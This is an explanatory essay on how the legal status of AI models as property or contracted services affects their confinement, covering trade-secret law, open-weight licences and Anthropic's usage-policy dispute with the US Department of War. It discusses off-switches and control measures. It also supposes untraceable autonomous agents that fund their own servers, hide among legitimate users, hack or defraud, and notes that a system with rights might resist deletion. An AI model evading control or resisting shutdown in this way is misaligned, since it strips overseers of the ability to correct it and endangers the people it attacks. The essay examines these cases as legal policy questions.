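# How the legal status of AI systems as property or contracted services affects their confinement and governance

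## The legal status of an AI model and the meaning of confinement

An AI model is legally a thing, which people and companies own, license, sell and supply as a service. They do so mostly under rules that lawmakers wrote for goods, software and contracts before such models existed. Developers (the companies that train models) and governments want to keep the most capable models within limits, which means running them only on certain machines, keeping them away from certain networks and being able to switch them off. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how far that control depends on a model's legal status. Some fear that nobody could lawfully switch off a model that had rights. Others expect that developers would control a model in much the same way whatever its legal status.

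In an ordinary week, a developer might copy a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that make up the model, onto a second set of machines, retrain one of the copies to refuse requests it used to answer, and switch off the original to free its servers for a successor. The developer does this without asking permission or filing anything with a court, and no official represents the model. It may have to consider the rights of customers whose contracts promise them the model until a certain date, or of writers who object to the use of their books in training, but the model itself has no rights against anyone.

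### Persons and things

An AI model's legal status depends on a division between legal persons and legal objects, which has roots in Roman law. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes this division as binary in most legal systems, including those of the United States, Europe and Canada. A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties of its own, such as a human being or a company. A legal object is anything the law treats as a thing about which persons hold rights and duties, such as a car, a dog or a computer program.

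When an object does damage, lawyers look for a person to hold responsible. A driver injured when a car's brakes fail can sue the manufacturer, and the victim of a dog bite can sue the owner, often under strict liability, which means that the victim need not prove carelessness. If no person is responsible, the event counts as an act of God. Even lawsuits that name an object as defendant fit this pattern. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), suing the casks let the court decide who could have them when the owner was absent or unknown, without holding the wine itself responsible.

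There are two kinds of legal person: human beings, whom the law recognises, and companies, which it creates. Human beings' basic rights rest on what they are, and a state has very little room to withdraw them. A court can dissolve a company, or "pierce the corporate veil", which means holding the people behind the company liable. Alexander and colleagues insist that nothing moves from one kind to the other, so giving an AI system a corporate form would not be a first step towards human-style rights.

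Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls the two kinds natural and juridical persons. His more unusual examples of juridical persons are temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador, which he counts as truly non-human persons. Alexander and colleagues disagree. On their reading, the person in the river case is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river is still an object. If they are right, a "corporate" AI person would be a legal entity set up around a model and run by people, and the model itself would still be an object.

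Different kinds of legal person can hold different rights. The Law Commission of England and Wales, a law reform body, described legal personality in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) as a bundle that typically includes owning property, making contracts, and suing and being sued (quoted in Artificial Lawyer, *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?*, 2025). The Commission thought it unclear whether any current AI system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality (reported in Legal Futures, *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*).

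### Where courts and legislatures have put AI

Alexander and colleagues surveyed tort (the law of compensation for harm), copyright, and AI safety rules. They found that wherever the law had ruled on AI's status, it treated AI as an object.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida tort case about a self-driving system, the dispute was over whether the driver, the company or others in the supply chain were to blame. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, also in Florida, concerns harm that a chatbot allegedly caused with its words. The plaintiff blames the company. In its motion to dismiss, the company implied that the user was responsible and added that users have a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's "speech". Neither side holds the chatbot itself responsible. The US Copyright Office accepts only legal persons as copyright holders, and the patent office rejects applications that list an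 AI as inventor.

Idaho and Utah have explicitly declared that AI is not a legal person. Most of the other instruments in the survey, including the European Union's AI Act, place duties on people and companies and treat the AI system as the thing those duties concern. Much of the survey's finding is therefore inferred, because most of these lawmakers and judges were settling other questions and took it for granted that AI is an object. The inference is still safe, since the apparent exceptions are gestures such as Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of "citizenship" to the robot Sophia, which Chesterman dismisses as a publicity stunt.

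Later authority is consistent with this. In February 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Michigan wrote in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that generative AI programs "are tools, not persons", according to Paul, Weiss's *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product*. In England the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026. Its starting premise, as Freshfields summarises it, is that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier ones by the same group, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*

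Classifying AI systems as legal objects does fit awkwardly in places. Colorado's 2024 AI statute defines a high-risk system as one that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", yet in law every such decision belongs to a human being or a company. Alexander and colleagues think that courts can tolerate this poor fit for now. They tentatively conclude that object status may become untenable for some future, more human-like systems, but they think personhood would cause worse problems for present ones. One reason is that developers copy and retrain models. If a model were legally a person, it would be hard to say which copy was that person, or whether a retrained copy still was. Chesterman reaches a similar position by different reasoning, arguing that most states could give AI systems legal personality but none has to, and that all should refrain for now.

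### What there is to classify

"The model" can refer to several things that lawyers can label separately. The server is easy to label because it is a machine that somebody owns, though the owner may be a cloud company that had no part in training the model. The weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, so their owner may not have the only copy. A running copy is a process on a server, and the next request may start another copy on a different server. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the supplier's machines and customers send requests over a network, so the customer buys a service. The output is the text, images or actions that a running copy produces.

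A single lawsuit can raise separate questions about a model and its outputs. Alexander and colleagues read the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about copyrighted works used in training, as concerning the Claude model itself. The judge also suggested, in a non-binding remark, that Claude's outputs might count as new creations.

An AI system can also have several legal labels at once. Alexander and colleagues list product, service, licence and internet platform as categories a court might choose from. The Texas attorney general has investigated chatbots as potentially harmful products. A subscriber to one of those chatbots has a service contract, and someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) typically takes it under a licence.

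Two rulings from February 2026 show how similar chatbots can lead to different legal results. In *Warner*, the defendants sought material from the plaintiff's use of ChatGPT to prepare her case, which she was pursuing without a lawyer. US law normally protects what a party prepares for a lawsuit unless the party discloses it to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. The court held that typing into a tool was not such a disclosure, according to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York federal court refused to protect a criminal defendant's exchanges with a publicly available AI platform. It found no lawyer-client relationship with the platform and no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*.

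One of several reasons the two courts reached different results is that the Michigan court treated the AI as a tool, while the New York court treated it as a service provided by a company. Another is that Heppner made his material without direction from a lawyer, which the New York court said would have left it unprotected even if he had written it by hand.

### Confinement and its forms

Confinement means limits on where a model runs, what it can reach and do, and whether anyone can copy it, change it or switch it off. In the strictest form, isolation, the model runs on machines with no connection to the internet or the rest of the company's systems. A looser form keeps the connection, but the developer decides which files, accounts and tools a running copy can reach and which employees can access the weights.

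Limits on use restrict the tasks a model performs. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and prohibit customers by contract from using it for purposes such as breaking into other people's computers. The developer can also keep the power to retrain, suspend or delete the model. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish suspension by an off-switch, which stops a system but stores its weights and current state so that someone can restart it, from deletion by a kill-switch, which erases it permanently.

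Nearly all forms of confinement depend on keeping track of a model's copies. Deleting one copy achieves little if another is running elsewhere. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and the developer can no longer isolate, suspend or delete it. The developer's only remaining control is the licence, which it can enforce only against people it can find and sue.

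### Power, duty and cost

Legal status could affect confinement in three ways, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another without notice.

An AI system's legal status could affect the power to confine it. An owner may usually lock up, change or destroy their property, while a state that locks up a human being has to give a lawful reason and follow a procedure. A change of status might therefore take away some of developers' current freedom. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) propose a status that would protect companion robots, AI tutors and similar systems from arbitrary deactivation, on the ground that people become attached to them and suffer when they vanish. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against personhood for the most advanced systems in *The Rights Monster*, calling it "both unjustified and disastrous", and treat the loss of control over AI as part of the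 legal problem.

Owning something does not give the owner unlimited power over it. The law treats animals as property, yet legislatures have passed welfare statutes that restrict what owners may do to them. Owners owe these duties to other legal persons rather than to the animals themselves. A legislature could protect an AI model from deletion in the same way, without making it a legal person.

Ownership allows a company to confine its model but does not require it to. As far as ownership goes, the company may also publish the weights. Any duty to confine the model has to come from somewhere else, such as a statute, a contract, or the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Similarly, owning a dog does not in itself require a fence, but owners put up fences because dogs are known to bite and the owner is responsible for the harm.

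If confinement fails and someone is harmed, the model cannot pay damages because it is legally a thing, so somebody else pays or the victim bears the loss. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that existing English law can mostly deal with such harm, but Legal IT Insider reports a significant limit, which is that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they could not have foreseen. Making the model a legal person would not obviously help the victim. Chesterman writes that if a self-driving car were a legal person, the manufacturer could send the injured party to the car, which owns nothing. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), owners could also split their business among many AI entities, each with almost no capital.

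Practical power over a model, legal duties concerning it and the cost of its accidents can each change without the others. For example, a developer is already free to transfer its model to a subsidiary. Its practical power over the model would hardly change, since it controls the subsidiary, but a different party might have to pay for an accident.

### The case that engineering decides

An opposing view is that legal status has little effect on confinement, because engineering and commercial interests determine how a model is confined. A company that sells access to a hosted model has good reason to guard the weights, whatever the model's legal status, because a leak would let competitors run the model themselves.

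*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a technical control system for AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions with little supervision. Every obligation in the system attaches to a legal person. An agent holds a credential that expires, and it must check in periodically. If it loses contact with the person it works for, its authority lapses and every checkpoint refuses it, without a judge having to decide the agent's legal status. If the law later recognised AI agents as persons, the obligations could attach to them directly without changing the system's structure.

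This gives some support to the rival account, but the design is only a proposal and has no performance record yet. The scheme also relies on law. It does not allow an agent with ambiguous ownership to be registered, so its technical controls depend on first establishing who is legally responsible for the agent.

Alexander and Simon supply better evidence. They ask what US law would allow if some future AI system counted as a natural person with a right to go on existing, though they do not think present language models qualify. They conclude that a mandatory off-switch would still be lawful, subject to regular safety review, because courts already balance one person's rights against another's safety. Treating the system as an object would save little more than "legal paperwork". They make an exception for permanent deletion, which they accept a system with rights might have grounds to resist.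 No court has tested these arguments, and how much the paperwork matters would depend on how quickly someone had to act.

The rival account explains the power to confine a model better than it explains the duty to confine it or the cost of doing so. Commercial interest explains why a developer protects its weights from thieves, but it explains less well why a developer would spend money to prevent harm to people who are not its customers, particularly harm it would not have to pay for.

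## Property: what the owner of a model may do with it

A developer that guards its weights against thieves and competitors relies mainly on property law. Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate powers, because different people can hold them at the same time. When a landlord lets a flat, for example, the tenant gains the power to keep others out, but the landlord can still sell it. Each of the main powers corresponds to a way of confining a model.

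| Power of an owner | Matching act of confinement |
|---|---|
| Exclude others | Keep outsiders, and most employees, away from the weights |
| Use | Choose the machines and networks on which the model runs, and the tasks it performs |
| Alter | Retrain the model, or add filters to its inputs and outputs |
| Transfer | Refuse to sell or license copies, so that fewer exist |
| Destroy | Delete the weights permanently |

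With a car, all these powers depend on one physical object, so the thief loses it when police recover it. Model weights can be copied, so a thief may still have a copy after the stolen weights are recovered.

Property law fits information badly. Low, Wan and Wu write in *The Future of Machines* that most legal systems do not recognise property rights in information, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. They regard "ownership" of data as a metaphor for control. Their subject is personal data, but model weights are information too. A developer that claims to own a model usually has narrower rights: a trade secret in the weights, possibly a copyright in them, and ownership of the machines that store them.

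### Trade secrets

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business or technical information, including programs and codes, can be a trade secret. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

The weights of a hosted model fit this definition well. Customers receive the model's answers without seeing the weights, so the developer can sell access for years and still keep the secret. The weights also have economic value. According to *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to protect weights in the memory of the chips that run them, the trained model is the whole product for many suppliers, and a competitor with a stolen copy could serve it at negligible extra cost.

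The owner can act against people who acquire the secret by theft, bribery, espionage or breach of confidence, and against people who use it when they have reason to know it was acquired that way. The owner has no claim against a competitor who reaches the same result independently or by reverse engineering. This matters for AI because researchers have shown that outsiders can imitate a model fairly easily by querying it and learning from the answers, as Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. To stop its customers from doing this, a developer depends mostly on its contracts with them.

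The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the federal courts of the western United States, requires that information be "actually secret" to qualify as a trade secret. A developer that puts its weights online for anyone to download therefore loses trade secret protection for them, and taking the download page offline a month later would not restore it.

The "reasonable measures" condition gives developers a reason to store weights securely. A developer that leaves its weights on an open server may have no trade secret claim if someone copies them. The access controls that confine the model therefore also preserve the developer's right to sue. How strict those controls must be is less clear, but a recent criminal case suggests that the standard is not very high.

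### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The trade secrets did not include model weights, but the same legal test would have applied to them.

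Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the information. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, that some documents carried no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information was already in published patents. The Justice Department's indictment listed guards, cameras and badge checks, and every employee had signed a confidentiality agreement, according to Fisher Phillips' *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict*. In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

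The jury gave no reasons, but it evidently accepted ordinary corporate security as reasonable. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, describes the requirement as "basic, good-faith measures". A developer could meet that standard and still lose its weights to a determined insider, as Google lost its documents to Ding. The law gives developers a reason to take basic precautions but little reason to go much further, so stronger security has to come from commercial caution or regulation.

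In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported. He also ordered restitution of nearly $190,000, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

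The case may deter other engineers, but it did little to contain the files. Ding uploaded them to his personal account on Google's cloud service and downloaded them to his computer in December 2023. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, almost two years after the uploads began. His lawyers said he never used the documents or passed them on. If the files had been model weights, he could have run the model or sent copies abroad before he was charged.

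### Copyright and hardware

Copyright would have an advantage over trade secrecy for developers because it survives publication and binds strangers. In the United States, however, a work generally needs a human author to be protected, and a model's weights come from an automated training process. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, a guide for researchers, calls it "not obvious" that weights would count as works of human authorship. US copyright also excludes methods, formulas and algorithms. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights may be purely functional in the same way, and conclude that they are largely not copyrightable.

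European lawyers have similar doubts about whether copyright protects model weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* discusses whether the people who control the training process could count as authors. They make high-level choices, but the resulting weights are often unpredictable and impossible to interpret, so the link between the two may be too weak. The article finds the functional nature of weights a harder obstacle, and considers the separate European database right as an alternative.

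Copyright in the weights may also exist and belong partly to other people. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that weights could be a compressed copy of the training works, or of something derived from them. If a court accepted this, a novelist whose books were in the training set might be able to object to the model being copied. The novelist would then hold a small part of the power to exclude, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

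Ownership of the hardware raises far fewer doubts. The company that bought a server may switch it off, disconnect it or remove its drives, whatever the legal status of the model weights stored on it. But this right covers only the copies on that machine, and when the developer rents its servers, the right belongs to the cloud company.

### The same weights in four places

How useful these rights are to a developer depends on where each copy of the model is. Suppose a developer finds that a model it trained is good at breaking into computers, and wants to isolate or delete every copy.

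A developer that keeps the only copy of a model on its own server may delete it, because it owns the machine and holds the trade secret. Deletion takes minutes if the developer knows where the backups are. Other people's rights could prevent it, for example through a customer's contract or a court order to preserve evidence. Outsiders have no general right to demand deletion, although a regulator might have one under public law.

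On a rented cloud server, the developer may still delete its copy, but it relies on the cloud company to erase that copy from every disk. The cloud company can shut down the server at any time because the machine is in its building, but its contract with the developer determines whether it is allowed to. The company does not acquire the trade secret by storing the weights, and copying them for its own use would be misappropriation. More people can also access the weights on a rented server. *CloakLM* rates the stage at which a model serves customers as high-risk for theft, partly because developers spread copies across rented chips and shared data centres.

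If a thief copies a model, the developer keeps its trade secret but loses practical control of the copy. It may not break into the thief's computer to delete the file, since US law makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and has no general exception for people recovering their own data, so it has to go to court. The U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* section on trade secrets allows a judge to order a seizure without warning the thief, but "only in extraordinary circumstances". The developer must show, among other things, that the thief has the secret, would ignore an ordinary order, and would hide or destroy the material if warned. It must also identify where the material is, as far as is reasonable.

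If the judge agrees to a seizure, federal officers carry it out, and the developer may not take part. The court keeps the seized material in its own custody. Until a hearing, normally held within seven days, it must keep any storage device off the internet unless both sides consent. The court can later order the thief to take steps to protect the secret. If the theft was wilful and malicious, it can also award additional damages of up to twice the ordinary award.

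All this works only on a copy that the developer can locate and US officers can reach. The trade secret statute covers some conduct abroad, such as when the thief is a US citizen or carried out part of the theft in the United States, but a US judge cannot send officers into a data centre in another country. Until someone seizes the copy, only the thief or the company hosting it for the thief can isolate or delete it.

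Finally, if the weights are public, anyone who has downloaded them may delete their own copy, but nobody can delete every copy. If the developer published the weights, it has also given up the trade secret and has no basis for a seizure. If a thief published them, the developer can still sue the thief. Its case against later downloaders weakens as the file spreads, because it has to argue that something thousands of people have is still secret.

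### Licences on open-weight models

Developers that publish weights normally attach a licence. Some licences forbid harmful uses, such as harassment or disinformation, while others impose few conditions. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, and the modified MIT licence on Moonshot AI's Kimi models, typically disclaim all responsibility for what the model produces, according to Reed Smith's *Who's liable if your AI model generates infringing content?*. A developer that chooses one of these makes little attempt to confine the model, so the stricter licences are a better test of whether licensing can confine one.

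A copyright licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. If nobody holds copyright in a model's weights, a person who downloads them needs no such permission, and breaking the licence does not infringe copyright. Henderson and Lemley think that probably nobody holds copyright in the weights of most models. The developer can still argue that the licence is a contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying material that copyright does not protect.

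A student might accept a licence that prohibits hacking, download the weights and give a copy to a friend without the licence file. If the friend then uses the model to break into a company's network, the developer may have a contract claim against the student, but the friend never agreed to the licence. The break-in is a crime whatever the licence says. Licence files do get removed in practice. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, a legal information page, reports that the Japanese company Rakuten deleted the original licence file from a model it had built on DeepSeek V3.

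When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, no developer had sued for money or an injunction over a breach of its model's terms, although there were obvious cases to bring. For example, people were using Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which its licence prohibited. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that misused open models. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should prohibit harmful uses directly instead of relying on private licences.

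A large company with a legal department will often obey a licence even when it is doubtful that a court would enforce it, because a lawsuit or a public accusation would hurt the company more than complying would. Licences are therefore useful for influencing reputable businesses, but they do not help much with confinement, where the concern is people who would ignore a licence anyway.

Legislation can strengthen a model's licence. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a licence term that keeps the system able to add hidden labels to the content it generates. If a developer learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer add the labels, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The statute imposes this duty to stop, so it does not depend on copyright. But the developer has to find out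 about the modification first, and revoking the licence does not remove the model from the licensee's computer.

After a model's weights are released, confinement depends on whoever runs each copy. A hospital can confine an open-weight model very well by running it on a machine with no internet connection, but this has no effect on anyone else's copy. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that organisations hosting such models may lack the contractual and technical protections that come with many hosted services, and advises them to add their own safeguards and human review.

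### Models without a traceable owner

The developer of a published model is usually known. Ownership is harder to settle when a system runs by itself, perhaps earning money and paying for its own servers, and nobody can tell who made it. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, asks who should own such a system. He gives three hypothetical examples: a developer loses track of a system, one AI agent creates another with no identifying information, and someone deliberately builds an untraceable agent to avoid taxes and liability.

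The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns agents that other agents create without instructions. Fagan thinks existing property law can supply an owner. Where the system is traceable, he relies on accession, the rule that the owner of one thing also owns whatever is closely connected to it, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. In his example, a company called Parent builds an AI tool to find gaps between existing patents, and the tool uses what it finds to set up its own business. Fagan gives the business to Parent because the tool could not have done anything without Parent's original work, and because Parent would invest less in such tools if it could not keep what they produced. He adds that a court could hold Parent strictly liable for the harm such tools do.

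Low and colleagues, discussing AI-generated inventions, are more cautious about accession. They point out that the rule rests on policy and has exceptions, such as swans, whose young do not simply go to the mother's owner. This only slightly weakens Fagan's case for accession, which depends mainly on incentives and uses the animals as illustrations. But a court could not settle a dispute over a runaway agent just by citing the rule that a calf belongs to the cow's owner.

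When nobody can trace an AI system's maker, Fagan proposes basing ownership on where the system is found. If an agent turns up on a company's private server, which outsiders cannot reach, it probably came from inside the company, and the company should own it. If the agent has moved to a commercial cloud, he prefers first possession, the rule that gives a wild animal to whoever captures it. The owner would be the first person to gain decrypted access to the agent's code. Fagan would not give the agent to the cloud company, because the company did nothing to attract it and has no special incentive to use it.

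Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty for systems that would not otherwise be worth capturing, including malicious agents that hack or defraud people. The bounty would go to the first person who takes custody of the system or eliminates it. Fagan sees no benefit in declaring the government the default owner, because the government would have no control until somebody secured the system, and the declaration would discourage others from trying.

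The proposal works best for an abandoned but useful system, such as an automated newsletter that still has subscribers. Somebody would probably want it. With a dangerous system the incentives change, since part of Fagan's reason for assigning an owner is to have someone who can bear the liability. A sensible person would take custody only if

V + B > C + L

where V is the value of the system to its new owner, B is the bounty, C is the cost of finding and decrypting it, and L is the liability the new owner can expect. Suppose that a hacking agent has no lawful value, costs $2 million to capture and exposes its owner to $50 million in expected claims. The bounty would have to exceed $52 million. The more dangerous the agent, the less anyone would want to own it.

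Fagan says little about this beyond writing, in a discussion of malicious systems on private servers, that insurance could cover the associated costs. An insurer would have to price the risk without knowing what the agent had done or how many copies existed, and the premium would add to the cost of capture. His bounty offers a better solution because it also pays for elimination. Someone who deletes the agent at once does not have to look after it, and a legislature could protect them from claims for harm the agent did earlier. The public would still pay to clean up after the agent's builder, who would have even more reason to stay hidden.

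Some people would want custody of a dangerous agent even without a bounty. A criminal group, for example, might value it because it can break into banks. First possession, as Fagan describes it, depends on who gets control first, regardless of the captor's purpose, so the rule would need an exception for captors who intend to keep using the agent for crime.

Capture is also a doubtful idea for software. Fagan favors decrypted access as a test because it is easy to verify, writing that "One either has control of the code or not." But while a hunter who catches an elk is the only person who has it, a person who decrypts an agent's code may have one copy while others continue to run elsewhere, and a second person could decrypt one of those the next day. A government paying a bounty for elimination would want proof that no copies remained, which the claimant could rarely give.

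Fagan acknowledges that breaking into a cloud account to capture an agent would normally be a crime, and he suggests changing the law to permit it. Such a law would have to let private bounty hunters enter accounts before anyone was sure that the agent inside had no owner. Fagan also expects malicious agents to hide by imitating legitimate users, so hunters would sometimes break into real customers' accounts by mistake.

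A cloud company is probably more useful than a bounty hunter against a dangerous agent running in the cloud. Fagan accepts that the host could be responsible if it can easily quarantine or eliminate the agent, and notes that hosts are generally liable if they knowingly facilitate illegal activity. Once someone has identified the account, the company can suspend it without decrypting anything or owning the agent. Finding the agent is harder, so a bounty for information about its location might achieve more than a prize for taking possession of it.

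## Service under contract: how terms of use limit a model and its users

A cloud company can suspend a suspicious account because the customer's program runs on the company's machines and their contract allows the suspension. The developers of most leading models control their customers in the same way, by hosting the models and selling access under terms of use.

Customers never get a copy of the model. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so even without a contract, the developer can monitor what customers do, refuse a request, replace the model with a new version, or cut a customer off.

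The contract determines when a developer may cut off a customer's access to a model. If a developer promises a hospital a year of service and cuts it off after a week, the cut-off works, but the developer has breached the contract and may owe the hospital damages. A developer may also have the right to stop a customer's use of the model but no means of stopping it, or even of finding out about it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was in that position with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

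### Claude in two settings

Anthropic limits its commercial models in three ways, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided a lawsuit between the company and the Department. It trains the models to follow human values and intentions more reliably. It runs safeguards alongside them that detect activity it considers harmful and sometimes intervene. It also has a usage policy in which users agree not to use Claude for certain purposes.

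Only the usage policy is a contract. The effects of training stay with a model wherever it runs, but the safeguards work only if the operator keeps them on. This made a large difference for Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, because Anthropic hands these models to the Department or one of its main contractors and has no access to them afterwards.

| Supplier's power | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on the Department's systems |
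|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Safeguards detect harmful activity in real time | Software records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them or the users' prompts |
| Refuse | Safeguards sometimes intervene | Safeguards cannot intervene, so any refusal comes from the model's training |
| Update | Anthropic can replace the model it serves | The Department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it |
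| Cut off | Anthropic can close an account | Anthropic cannot shut the model down |

Once Claude Gov was in place, Anthropic had about as much practical control over it as a developer has over a downloaded open-weight model. The main difference was that Anthropic knew which organisations had the model, and they had accepted Anthropic's terms. The court called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit".

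### Whom the terms bind

Privity, the rule that a contract binds only the people who made it, weakens both the terms of a hosted model and the licence on an open-weight one. Suppose a developer's terms forbid fraud, and a customer uses the model to write letters that trick a pensioner out of $100,000. The pensioner can sue the customer for deceit, and prosecutors can charge him. But she normally cannot sue him for breaking the developer's terms, because he made that promise only to the developer.

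As an exception, US courts let outsiders enforce a contract if the parties intended it to benefit them, as with the person named in a life insurance policy. England has a similar rule under a 1999 statute, but the parties can opt out and routinely do in commercial contracts. A general ban on fraud in a model's terms would rarely help the pensioner under either rule, because it protects the public at large and doesn't identify her.

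The developer could sue the customer, but it has little reason to. Contract damages would compensate the developer only for its own loss, which is probably small because this customer has paid his subscription. A court might order him to stop, but the developer can stop him faster by closing his account, though he may then open another or move to a different supplier. The developer's weak incentive to sue helps explain why Henderson and Lemley could find no developer that had sued over a breach of its model's terms.

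The supplier and customer can also change their contract by agreement, and the supplier can ignore a breach. They need no one else's consent and usually do not have to tell anyone. A large customer can therefore negotiate an exemption from a usage policy, whereas a car manufacturer cannot exempt a driver from the speed limit.

A contract can also limit what the supplier pays if the model harms the customer's business. The limit mainly affects how the supplier and customer split the cost, because it does not bind outsiders. An injured outsider can still sue the supplier in tort, although the outcome may depend on whether a hosted model counts as a product.

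The model is the subject of the contract, as a hired car is, and not a party to it, so the terms do not oblige the model to do anything. A developer that wants a model to follow a rule has to train it or filter its outputs. The contract's inability to bind the model is a serious limitation with AI agents, because an agent may act in a way that neither the supplier nor the customer wanted. The terms cannot prevent such an action, though they can specify in advance which of the two is liable to the other for it.

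### Anthropic's two forbidden uses

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the usage policy that the Department's platform partners had accepted was looser than the commercial one. It allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

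The reference to partners matters because of privity. Where the Department used Claude through a contractor, it was the contractor that had agreed to Anthropic's policy. If the Department had broken the policy, Anthropic's most obvious claim would have been against the contractor, which might have known no more about the operation than Anthropic did.

In autumn 2025 the Department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude by the Department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Department contract for AI services.

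The Department and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide what the models were fit for. According to the court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Department's position was that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the prohibitions by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance that AI makes possible.

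Amodei's argument about warfare is a stronger one for a supplier to make than his argument about surveillance, because Anthropic had trained and tested the model and knew how it failed. Even so, the Department runs its own tests before it deploys a model. The surveillance argument was a complaint about the state of the law, on which a software company has no special authority, though it needs none to turn down a sale.

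Anthropic was also willing to consider exceptions. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get one. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond the usage policy. Still, an officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike having to call a supplier for an exception.

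On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, the Department might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can bargain or go elsewhere, but the Department could also threaten to use government powers.

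Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March the Department issued formal designations under two statutes. The next morning Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract.

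### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because each statute has its own route to review. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in Washington that the government could decline to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Declining to buy is the normal remedy when two parties cannot agree on terms. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

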